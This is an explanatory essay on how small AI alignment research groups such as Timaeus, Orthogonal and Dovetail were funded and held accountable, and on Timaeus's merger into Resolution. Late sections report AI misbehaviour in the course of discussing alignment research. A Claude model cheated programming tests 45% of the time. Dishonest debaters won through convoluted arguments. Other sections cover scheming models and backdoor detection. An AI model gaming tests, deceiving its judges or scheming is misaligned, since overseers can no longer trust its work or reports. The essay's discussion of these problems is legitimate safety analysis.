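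When Manifund began regranting, it complained that donors had no equivalent of the charity evaluator GiveWell, "just a mass of opaque, hard-to-evaluate research orgs". It published regrantors' names and reasons so that people could comment and each regrantor would build a track record. This made grant decisions easier to inspect, but not the research. Ryan Kidd, a regrantor who backed Timaeus, wrote on Manifund's site that he knew of very little public analysis of what AI safety organizations achieve. Outsiders have mostly had to rely on the groups' own reports.

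### What Timaeus said it would do

Timaeus's founders described their six-month test in their 2023 proposal on Manifund. They planned to finish analysing the toy network, do the same for induction heads, and look for phase transitions in models that other researchers already partly understood. They would then compare what they found at each transition with the structures those researchers had found at the end of training.

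Timaeus's founders didn't specify what result would count as failure. They wrote in one place that they would find out whether the agenda "has legs", and in another that they expected to confirm that it was viable. In February 2024, Timaeus replaced phase transitions with "developmental stages" but still concluded that it had validated the basic premises of its agenda. A sceptic could reasonably say that it had changed its standard for success. But the founders had written down the original question, so anyone could see the change, and Timaeus explained it openly. It also pointed readers to Joar Skalse's criticism of singular learning theory.

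Timaeus's reports also contained dated targets, several of which it missed:

| Target | Set in | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, by the end of 2024 | February 2024 | By mid-2024 Timaeus had limited experience of measuring the smallest version, and by February 2025 it was measuring much larger models |
| Have some idea by mid-2024 whether it could automate the search for circuits, the parts of a network that carry out particular tasks | February 2024 | In February 2025 it still expected new techniques for this later that year |
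| Finish singular psychometrics, its test for memorized answers, by April 2025 | February 2025 | Timaeus never published it |
| Finish its work on compressing stolen model weights by April 2025 | February 2025 | A related paper appeared in October 2025 |

Missing dates like these is normal in research, and a group that set none would have looked more reliable. The summaries warrant more caution. Timaeus opened its February 2025 annual report by announcing that it had eliminated its main concerns about tractability. Later in the report, it acknowledged that it had not yet shown that its techniques would work on models with hundreds of billions of parameters or make AI safer.

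Timaeus was slowest to report on the project for which it had raised only $80,680. In early 2025 it told Manifund's donors to expect a final update that April. Hoogland posted it 16 months late, in August 2026, and apologized for the delay. His update covered all four proposed projects, including one Timaeus had never started, which is more than many grantees report. But Timaeus had already merged into Resolution, so the public account came too late to help anyone judge whether Timaeus deserved its larger grants. Large funders could presumably ask for the details earlier.

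### What referees added

By February 2025, AISTATS had accepted Timaeus's paper on estimating the local learning coefficient (LLC), and ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences, had accepted its paper on attention heads as a "spotlight". Three more papers were under review, including the study of developmental stages, which had won a best-paper award at a workshop. ICML, another main conference, accepted *Patterning* in 2026.

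Peer review is the clearest difference between Timaeus and the other two groups. Referees didn't need to know or trust the founders, and they had to engage with the mathematics, which a donor such as Adam Gleave had not done in depth. But referees judged individual papers, whereas donors cared most about whether the work would help with alignment. A referee can find an estimator accurate and still think it will do nothing for alignment.

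Peer review was also slow. The LLC paper first appeared in 2023, and Timaeus had raised $800,000 by mid-2024, before either conference had accepted any of its work. Early funders had to decide without peer review, which could inform only the later, larger grants.

Outsiders can also test the work. Timaeus released its measurement code as a Python package and shares trained models on Hugging Face, including one with about a billion parameters. Hoogland reported that someone outside Timaeus had successfully used its Bayesian influence function to detect backdoors. That may be better evidence than a conference acceptance, because the method had to work for someone who hadn't invented it.

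### Altair's accounts

Altair wrote *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* as what he called a "due diligence" report. Besides the $24,000 or so that he had paid the fellows for about 1,000 hours of research, he listed:

- $2,600 on the website
- $800 on a logo and illustrations
- $240 on copy-editing
- $200 on running the fellows' talks and editing the videos

With the fellows' pay, that comes to about $27,840, or a little under half of his $60,000 grant. The fellows had worked fewer hours than he had planned, which left more for the extension. His group had the least money and published the most detailed account of its actual spending. Timaeus had published a planned budget, but its February 2025 report gave only its initial budget and its total funding for 2025, not how it had spent the money in between.

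Altair also said that the fellowship had produced no papers mainly because it had produced hardly any results. Researchers on an experimental project can train a small model, test a hypothesis and write a paper within three months, even if the hypothesis turns out to be wrong. Agent foundations work seems to take longer. He added that this was partly his own fault, because he knew of other theorists who had done similar work in three months, and he had encouraged the fellows to spend time explaining existing mathematics.

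Altair thought somebody could have turned the fellows' material into papers, but that these would mostly have wasted readers' time. However, he believes the LessWrong community is wrong to publish so little in ordinary academic venues, and he was open to the argument that aiming for papers would lead to more results.

He was unusually blunt in assessing himself. He said he was teaching himself graduate mathematics with some success and could hold his own in technical conversations at conferences, but he had trouble keeping up with the fellows' projects and had done three years of research without a result. Anonymous feedback on his leadership had been almost entirely positive, but he gave it limited weight because he thought other charismatic people had sometimes attracted money and followers and used them badly. He suspected that his confidence sometimes led more impressionable people to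 follow his suggestions, and he asked readers to send him anonymous opinions of his ability.

Altair's report is more believable because he was applying for more grants at the time and had good reason to make himself look better than it did. But a funder still couldn't tell from it whether results were on the way. Three years without one could mean that the problem is hard or that the researcher isn't good enough, and Altair didn't claim to know which. Santiago Cifuentes's theorem a year later supports Altair's choice of problems and people, though it is weak evidence about his own research.

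### Orthogonal's public record

Orthogonal was due $713,000 in 2023, almost twelve times Altair's grant, but outsiders have much less information for judging its work than they do for Altair. Its research posts and donation page are the closest things to a progress report. The posts are informative about QACI, including the problems Tamsin Leake couldn't solve, but neither they nor the outdated donation page accounts for money or staff.

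Orthogonal's $713,000 was for general support, so unlike Timaeus, it had no published list of projects to compare with its results. It may have reported to its funders privately, but the public can only infer from its posts what the money paid for.

### Keeping research private

Part of the difference comes from Orthogonal's rules on publication. In the launch announcement, Leake promised significant caution about "exfohazards", meaning information that becomes dangerous when it spreads. Orthogonal's posts are unlisted by default, so anyone with the link can read them, but they don't appear in the site's listings. Leake pointed to the policy of Conjecture, an alignment company, for deciding who inside Orthogonal should know what.

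Timaeus decided case by case whether to publish its research. When it launched, a commenter worried that interpretability could help people build dangerous systems long before anyone knew how to direct a superintelligence. Timaeus replied that it did not publish by default, but that it saw no significant risk in its current projects. Another reader argued for a strong presumption in favour of publishing this kind of work. By mid-2024 Timaeus had roughly adopted that position for new projects, and planned to submit them to the main conferences and journals unless a project seemed likely to advance AI capabilities.

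Small alignment groups have serious reasons to keep their work secret. Nobody can take back a published idea, and AI companies have many more people than a small nonprofit to put it to use. A theory of how networks learn could help someone train more capable ones well before it helps anyone align them. Orthogonal has an even stronger case for secrecy, because if Leake is right that publishing a design for a goal-directed AI would soon be fatal, sharing progress towards one would be reckless.

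Outsiders can't distinguish a careful group that keeps its successes private from a group that is stuck. Timaeus had a small version of this problem. In their 2023 proposal, its founders said they thought the risk of speeding up capabilities was quite low for the next year. They were less confident about the longer term and declined to explain how it might happen. They planned a confidential assessment, and at launch Timaeus promised to have "institutional forms" for handling the risk by the end of its research sprint. Its February 2024 report doesn't mention either. The assessment may well have taken place, but the public can't learn anything from it.

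Secrecy also keeps out people who could find mistakes, which is especially harmful in theory, where there may be no experiment to expose an error. Skalse could criticize singular learning theory because its supporters had explained it in public, and Daniel Murfet conceded in response that some of those explanations were misleading. A group can still show private work to a few chosen readers. Orthogonal wanted to discuss research and strategy with MIRI, and said it already shared most of MIRI's views on AI risk. MIRI might therefore have caught mathematical errors, but it was less likely to challenge the assumptions behind Orthogonal's plan.

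### Mentors, funders and advisers

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, supervised Hoogland at MATS, later led the Manifund grant that started Timaeus, and was one of its two advisers at launch. Kidd, another of the four regrantors, co-directs MATS. These ties were public, and Timaeus described all three of Hubinger's roles in its launch announcement.

The argument for allowing this is that somebody had to judge the founders before their organization had results. Hubinger was one of the few people with money to give who knew how Hoogland worked. Richardson praised the grant for this reason, though he called his review "low-confidence hot takes" and was assessing his own employer's programme. Manifund's donors had also given Hubinger a budget so that he could use his own judgement, and three other regrantors agreed with him.

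An adviser who also funded a project has to admit that his grant was a mistake if he decides the project isn't working. Kidd acknowledged a similar problem when he funded a different project, writing that the success of the projects he backs probably helps determine whether he remains a regrantor. To limit his conflict of interest, he funded only part of that project and left the rest to others. Disclosing a conflict lets readers discount the funder's opinion, but it doesn't give them an independent one. It also doesn't help equally good researchers who never had a mentor with grant money.

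When Gleave supported Timaeus in 2024, he disclosed that he met its staff about once a month and that FAR AI might earn a little rent if Timaeus grew, but said he had no seat on its board or authority over anyone there. Austin Chen of Manifund replied that regrantors and donors could generally have conflicts of interest as long as they declared them. Chen would very likely have approved even a grant from Gleave to FAR AI itself, if Gleave thought the project important.

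The defence is convincing for the first $142,000, because the sum was small, the test was short and there was little other evidence. It gets weaker as the sums grow, because funders can then consult people with no ties to the group. Most of Timaeus's later money came through SFF and Open Philanthropy, which ran their own processes.

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel co-founded Timaeus, helps organize the ILIAD conferences and runs Iliad, which wants to create more groups like Timaeus. He therefore helps decide which theories get attention and new recruits, and he has reasons to think well of one of them, singular learning theory. The first ILIAD programme doesn't look slanted towards that theory, since only one of five tracks covered it. Few people understand this mathematics well enough to organize a conference on it, and most of them will have a favourite theory. Meetings on singular learning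 theory have also attracted critics such as Skalse.

### The Shallow Reviews as an outside check

The annual Shallow Reviews come closest to an independent record of all three groups. They list research agendas across the field, with recent outputs, rough staff numbers and known criticisms. The latest, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), has about 800 links, up from about 300 the year before.

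| Group | 2024 review | 2025 review |
|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | Perhaps 10 or more full-time staff; $700,050 in announced funding | Main name under developmental interpretability, with criticisms by Skalse and Vaintrob |
| Orthogonal | QACI: 1–10 staff, one output, $55,000, no criticisms found | No entry for QACI |
| Dovetail | 2 staff, $60,000, output "mostly exposition but it's early days" | Part of the entry on agent foundations |

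Some of these details are unreliable. The $55,000 listed for QACI equals the second tranche of Orthogonal's Lightspeed grant, so the compilers probably found one line of the funding table and missed the rest. The true figure was about 13 times as high. The entry also lists no critiques of QACI, although readers had criticized it at length under Leake's posts. One commenter on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* pointed out that a critique of QACI no longer opened and that its author seemed to have deleted it, which may explain the omission.

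QACI's absence in 2025 is hard to interpret. Arb Research kept separate lists of agendas with no public output that year and of inactive agendas, and QACI is on neither. The table on the Shallow Review site doesn't list it among the theory agendas either. The compilers had reorganized their categories, and they warned that an omission is not strong evidence against a paper or researcher. They spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information, so they could easily miss a group that prefers unlisted posts.

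The reviews are also less independent than they look. In 2024 Altair posted corrections to his own entry in the comments, supplying the staff figure and a missing name, and the compilers accepted them. Manifund donors and Open Philanthropy helped pay for that edition, and Coefficient Giving funded the next. These ties don't seem to have made the compilers flatter anyone, and in 2025 they even left Coefficient Giving off the list of funders for Timaeus's agenda.

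The compilers say that they don't judge quality and that activity is not the same as progress. Their 2025 list of outputs in agent foundations includes Altair's retrospective, in which he explained why he had no papers.

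## The merger of Timaeus into Resolution

In the spring of 2026 Timaeus had about 20 people, grants from several funders and papers at the main machine learning conferences. A few months later it was part of Resolution, a much larger nonprofit for researchers from Timaeus and the alignment team at UK AISI. Jacob Pfau and the other founders of Resolution announced it on 10 June as Sequent, but it soon changed its name.

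### Seven founders and $160 million

Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, had held the same post at UK AISI. Before that he worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, where he helped establish training models on human feedback, now a standard alignment technique. According to Resolution's launch announcement, Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts also came from UK AISI, while Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi came from Timaeus. The seven included three of Timaeus's four original founders. The fourth, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, was running Iliad. UK AISI had given Timaeus grants, so the merger brought together a funder's former staff and one of its grantees.

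The organization dropped its first name after two weeks because a friend of the founders had launched a formal verification startup called Sequent about a month before they launched theirs. Resolution said its new name refers both to a method of generating proofs in logic and to the resolution of singularities, which rewrites a singular shape in a smooth form that is easier to analyse. Watanabe's theory depends on the resolution of singularities.

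Coefficient Giving granted $160 million six weeks after the first conversation. Of this, $108 million is certain, about 43 times Timaeus's budget for 2025. The other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs. Resolution plans to spend the money on researchers, AI model usage and processors for small and medium-sized experiments, but not on large training runs.

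By early August Resolution was "approaching 30 staff", according to *Open Thread 445* on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Most of them probably joined through the merger.

| | Timaeus | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 20 in April 2026 | Almost 30 in August 2026; aims for 40–80 by mid-2028 |
| Money | About $2.5 million for 2025 | $108 million, plus $52 million with conditions |
| Funders | Several | Coefficient Giving alone at first |
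| Research | Singular learning theory (SLT) | Learning theory, scalable oversight, complexity theory, personas, agent foundations and philosophy |
| Beginners | Hired research assistants from 2023 | Does not plan to recruit them for now |

### Confidence before the machine exists

AI companies mostly watch how a model behaves and correct what goes wrong. Before anyone trains a superintelligence, Resolution wants reasons to expect that good behaviour in tests will carry over to situations nobody can safely test. Some of those reasons might come from a better science of how training shapes networks, which was Timaeus's subject. Others might come from asymptotic guarantees, which are theorems showing that a training method's risk of unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably low with enough training time and data. The founders don't expect to prove such theorems for real neural networks, but they hope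 to prove them under simplifying assumptions and then move actual training closer to those assumptions.

Irving explained why he distrusts tests in an interview that Tom Reed recorded on 29 June for the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours. He said that a Go program trained for long enough against one weak opponent learns tricks that beat that opponent, but then loses badly to a strong one. People judging a superintelligence would be in the weak opponent's position. He also recalled that Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot, had learned to avoid racist answers to factual questions, but wrote racist poems when the team trained it to write poetry.

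Other researchers had grown more optimistic by then. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough. David Dalrymple, who advised Timaeus when it launched, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Against such optimism, Irving argues that the good news comes from models people can still supervise. Nobody can settle this yet, but a 5% chance of extinction would still justify a lot of research that the companies aren't doing.

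### Whether small groups failed because they were small

The founders' case for a large organization starts from the claim that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet affected how companies train their most advanced models. The claim covers Timaeus, Orthogonal and Dovetail.

It is less clear that their size was the obstacle. Timaeus was less than three years old and doing well by academic standards. The references of *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (2026) list two more of its papers on susceptibilities, besides *Patterning*, as 2026 conference papers. Its work may also have been getting closer to practical use. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (November 2026) cites *Patterning in practice*, in which George Wang, Elizabeth Donoway and Murfet use susceptibilities to remove biases from reward models, the networks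 that score a model's answers during training. Reward models are more relevant to AI companies than bracket-sorting is. But the project extends work Timaeus had already begun, so it is poor evidence of what the merger added.

Irving's career suggests another explanation. He worked on human feedback inside the companies that trained the models, where good ideas could be used immediately. Resolution's founders considered joining a company but decided against it for two reasons. They think most safety research inside the companies has narrowed to a few experimental approaches, and that outsiders can speak more freely if alignment turns out to be very hard ("We might need to yell"). In *Import AI 461*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark also welcomed this independence.

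Irving later said that the announcement had made the yelling sound like a last resort. He wants Resolution to publish obstacles as it finds them and to celebrate them as much as successes. Complexity theorists, who study how much computation problems require, already do this. Some of their best-known results show that whole families of methods can't settle a famous question. If Resolution produces similar results for alignment, it could influence companies or governments even if it doesn't improve any training methods.

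### Computing, engineers and locked-up models

The founders also argue that automating research takes more engineering, computing and security than a small nonprofit can afford. Timaeus listed computing among its main needs in 2024, but it was already using AI research assistants before the merger, so small groups can automate part of their work. Resolution's advantage would be that it could run many investigations at once and have engineers build tools that every research area can use.

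The argument about security is harder to check. AI companies increasingly delay or withhold general release of their strongest models, and may share them only with groups that can protect them. A single organization can spread the cost of that protection over several agendas. But good security doesn't guarantee access, and the founders acknowledge that a company might not be free to share a model even if it wanted to.

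### Filling each other's gaps

The founders think that no single agenda is very likely to succeed by itself, but that partial successes could fit together, which makes scale more important. Their main example combines the agendas of Timaeus and UK AISI. SLT might show when in training to intervene and which features of a model will respond, but it wouldn't specify how the model should behave. Scalable oversight could do that by providing a training signal even where people can't check the model's work directly.

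Oversight also has gaps. In debate, a method Irving helped invent, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person judges them. The hope is that exposing a lie is easier than defending one. Beth Barnes tested this at OpenAI with human debaters and physics problems. Some dishonest debaters won by giving an argument so long and complicated that neither side could find the flaw. The honest debater could say only that something was wrong somewhere, so the judge heard a plausible case with no specific rebuttal. Irving says this problem still has no good solution.

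A version of debate in which honesty is the best strategy would be useless if training never led the debaters to that strategy. Whether training would do so is a question for learning theory and game theory, and some of the needed mathematics exists. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) cites classic results on how players who adapt over many rounds reach an equilibrium.

People in separate organizations can also combine ideas. Timaeus and UK AISI worked together on compressing stolen weights before the merger, and Abram Demski found his ideas converging with those of colleagues who had no common employer. The founders answer that separate groups exchange ideas too slowly. If they do so every six months and superintelligence arrives in two or three years, they get four to six exchanges. Irving considers that timing the most likely, and if he is right, the argument is strong.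 If superintelligence is ten years away, separate groups would have about 20 exchanges, and they would be less likely to share one another's mistakes.

### Betting on automated theory

Resolution plans to automate theory because a computer can check a proof. An AI can attempt a theorem a thousand times, and nobody has to read the failures. Experiments provide a further check, since a theory with correct proofs can still make wrong predictions about a real network. At the launch, the founders cited AI's recent disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture as a sign that the time had come. They were right that AI would be able to do very hard mathematics. AI mathematics has advanced quickly since then, and in November OpenAI published proofs on major open problems in optimization.

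Those problems already had exact statements, while people in alignment theory are often still looking for exact statements of theirs. The theorem Alex Altair hopes for still lacks definitions, so an AI can't try to prove it yet. But Santiago Cifuentes's extension of the DeepMind theorem is the kind of work an automated prover could take on now.

Resolution's founders accept that choosing definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics and that AI is worse at it than the best people. In their plan, researchers propose definitions while AI generates conjectures, proves them or finds counterexamples, and runs numerical checks. Few strong mathematicians have looked for the right definitions, so Irving hopes they are fairly simple. If so, some could take six months or a year to find. Much of the early work will be more mundane, such as writing instructions for coding agents and having one company's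 model check another's.

### Irving's own warning

A month before the launch, Irving and three UK AISI colleagues, including Pfau, had published a warning about this kind of plan. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that even if the AIs doing the research aren't secretly sabotaging it, automation could produce a convincing but badly wrong judgement that the next model is safe.

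They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a stated theorem, from fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may disagree. Deciding how much an honesty test reveals about a future superintelligence is fuzzy, and people's judgement of such questions is often systematically wrong. An AI trained on human approval will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss. It may also make errors so unlike human ones that nobody thinks to check for them. Current models give reason for concern. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible programming tasks, it tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time.

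Combining evidence is another fuzzy task. Suppose there is an even chance that a new model is scheming, and ten studies all come out well. Each study was half as likely to come out well if the model is scheming as if it isn't. If the studies are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose they all rely on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, and if it is false, they would come out well even if the model is scheming. The chance of scheming is then about 17%, although no single study contains a mistake. AI researchers that share the same training are especially likely to share assumptions.

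In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Irving expects this to work better for capabilities research than for alignment. A mistake in capabilities research produces a weak model, which somebody notices and fixes, but a mistake in aligning a superintelligence might leave nobody able to fix it.

Some evidence points the other way. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods reduced all ten significantly. A longer account, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), cautions that public benchmarks or automated audits could measure all ten problems, and that the results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

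Jan Leike of Anthropic is more hopeful about the fuzzy part. In *Alignment is not solved*, he suggests training models on examples of good research taste, or letting them try many ideas and repeatedly replicate the most interesting findings. Replication would catch flukes, but not a wrong assumption that every replication shares. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* takes an intermediate position. It argues that people can evaluate alignment experiments about as well as other normal science but may struggle with less empirical work.

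Resolution's theory contains both kinds of task. A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, however strange the proof, but not that the assumptions describe a real AI, which safety also depends on. The founders acknowledge that their theories will be toy models, so even a formal proof will leave doubt that an experiment could reduce. Automation will probably produce many more theorems about alignment, but how much they improve safety depends on judgements that the founders don't yet know how to automate.

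### Directors and a shared budget

Resolution has a federated structure, meant to keep the advantages of small teams. A handful of research directors choose the direction, culture and staff of their own areas, and all report to Irving. The areas can differ in size, and one may need only a few people. The list of areas isn't final, because it depends on which directors join.

Irving told 80,000 Hours that he wouldn't put everything into one area even if superintelligence seemed very close, because additional computing power brings diminishing returns, people will probably still disagree about timing at the very end, and researchers who fear sudden dismissal work badly. These reasons are sensible, but Resolution's directors will still have less independence than Timaeus's founders had. Timaeus could spend most of its grants as it liked and look for another funder if one disagreed. Resolution's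 directors have to get computing power from a shared pool, and in an automated organization access to it matters almost as much as the freedom to hire. The rules for dividing the pool seem to be unsettled, since MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts (Resolution)* lists improving the compute allocation system among possible projects for trainees.

### MIRI's theorists find an employer

The members of the agent foundations team are Jeremy Gillen, Demski, Scott Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni. The team plans to continue in the spirit of the one that left MIRI in 2024. Its projects include Demski's work on trust, better foundations for game theory, and a theory of concepts that builds on Eisenstat's *Condensation*.

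In the team's announcement, *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen writes that the team's research, like most AI safety work, probably won't be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and that delaying or stopping the race towards it is generally more important. The team joined partly to see whether AI could speed up its research, and Gillen isn't sure how much it will. Gillen had also worried that Resolution's automation work might make AI more capable, but Gillen's best guess now is that Resolution will avoid research likely to do that. Still, the team doesn't want its move to be taken as a moral or technical endorsement of everything else at Resolution.

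Resolution is in a hurry, so it seems odd that it would hire people who expect to be too late. The founders reply that parts of an ambitious theory can be useful before the whole is finished, for instance by improving oversight methods for language models. A portfolio should also include something for the case in which superintelligence takes longer. Irving agrees with Gillen about the race. Asked when AI development should slow down, he answered "Now". They disagree more about how much theory can achieve in a short time than about the danger. Gillen says Resolution plans to publish some of its internal discussions on this, which would let outsiders see how much dissent the structure allows.

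### One funder and a shortage of people

Timaeus had drawn on at least half a dozen sources of money. Resolution began with only Coefficient Giving, so a change in that funder's priorities could affect six research areas at once. The collapse of FTX showed how quickly a dominant funder can disappear. The founders want a mixture of funders once they have shown that partly automated theory works, and they expect new money from the OpenAI Foundation and from people made rich by Anthropic's stock market listing. That would spread the risk, though it might make it more awkward to speak out about those two companies.

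The decision was also much less competitive than the Alignment Project, the grant programme that Resolution's UK AISI founders had run. AISI received more than 800 applications from 42 countries for the programme's first 60 grants, and shortlisted 101. Neither of the published conditions on Resolution's last $52 million concerns research results. That is defensible, because a group that must show success by a deadline has less reason to publish the obstacles it finds, but the arrangement does give Resolution an incentive to grow.

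To grow, Resolution must hire experienced researchers, whom small groups also need. Timaeus had long been short of them, and Irving found that even UK AISI attracted talented juniors much more easily than senior people. Resolution pays well above the usual rates for nonprofits and universities, so it will probably hire many of the researchers that small groups want. The founders admit that they may make the shortage worse. They also hope to recruit strong mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists who have never worked on alignment, which would enlarge the supply. Whether the field gains depends on how many of the 40 to 80 people come from outside it.

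Resolution doesn't currently plan to hire people who need substantial mentoring, and the founders concede that this may reduce opportunities for beginners. Timaeus had trained research assistants who went on to write some of its main papers, so the merger closed an entry point that had worked. The founders suggest postdoc-like positions for younger people with their own research agendas, and working with organizations that focus on training. Gillen's team intends to hire interns and junior researchers later, so the policy may not last.

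### Money for groups that stayed small

Resolution's grant includes what it calls a small budget for regranting, to support good alignment research elsewhere and infrastructure the whole community uses. Resolution doesn't say how large this budget is, but even 1% of the guaranteed $108 million would be $1.08 million, about what the Transformative AI Fund started with.

Small theory groups might gain more than money from Resolution. It employs people who can read the proofs, whereas earlier funders mostly had to trust the researchers. It also hopes to share its automation tools with other organizations, as far as its security rules permit, and has promised to argue for smaller groups to funders. Holness-Tofts offers to mentor founders of new research organizations through MATS, and one possible project there is launching or revamping Resolution's own grantmaking.

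Resolution would be choosing among groups that compete with it for researchers, and it will find theories close to its own easiest to judge. Dovetail works on questions that Gillen's team cares about, so it could be a natural candidate for funding. A group like Orthogonal, which keeps much of its research private and considers most interpretability work harmful, would probably still need a separate funder.
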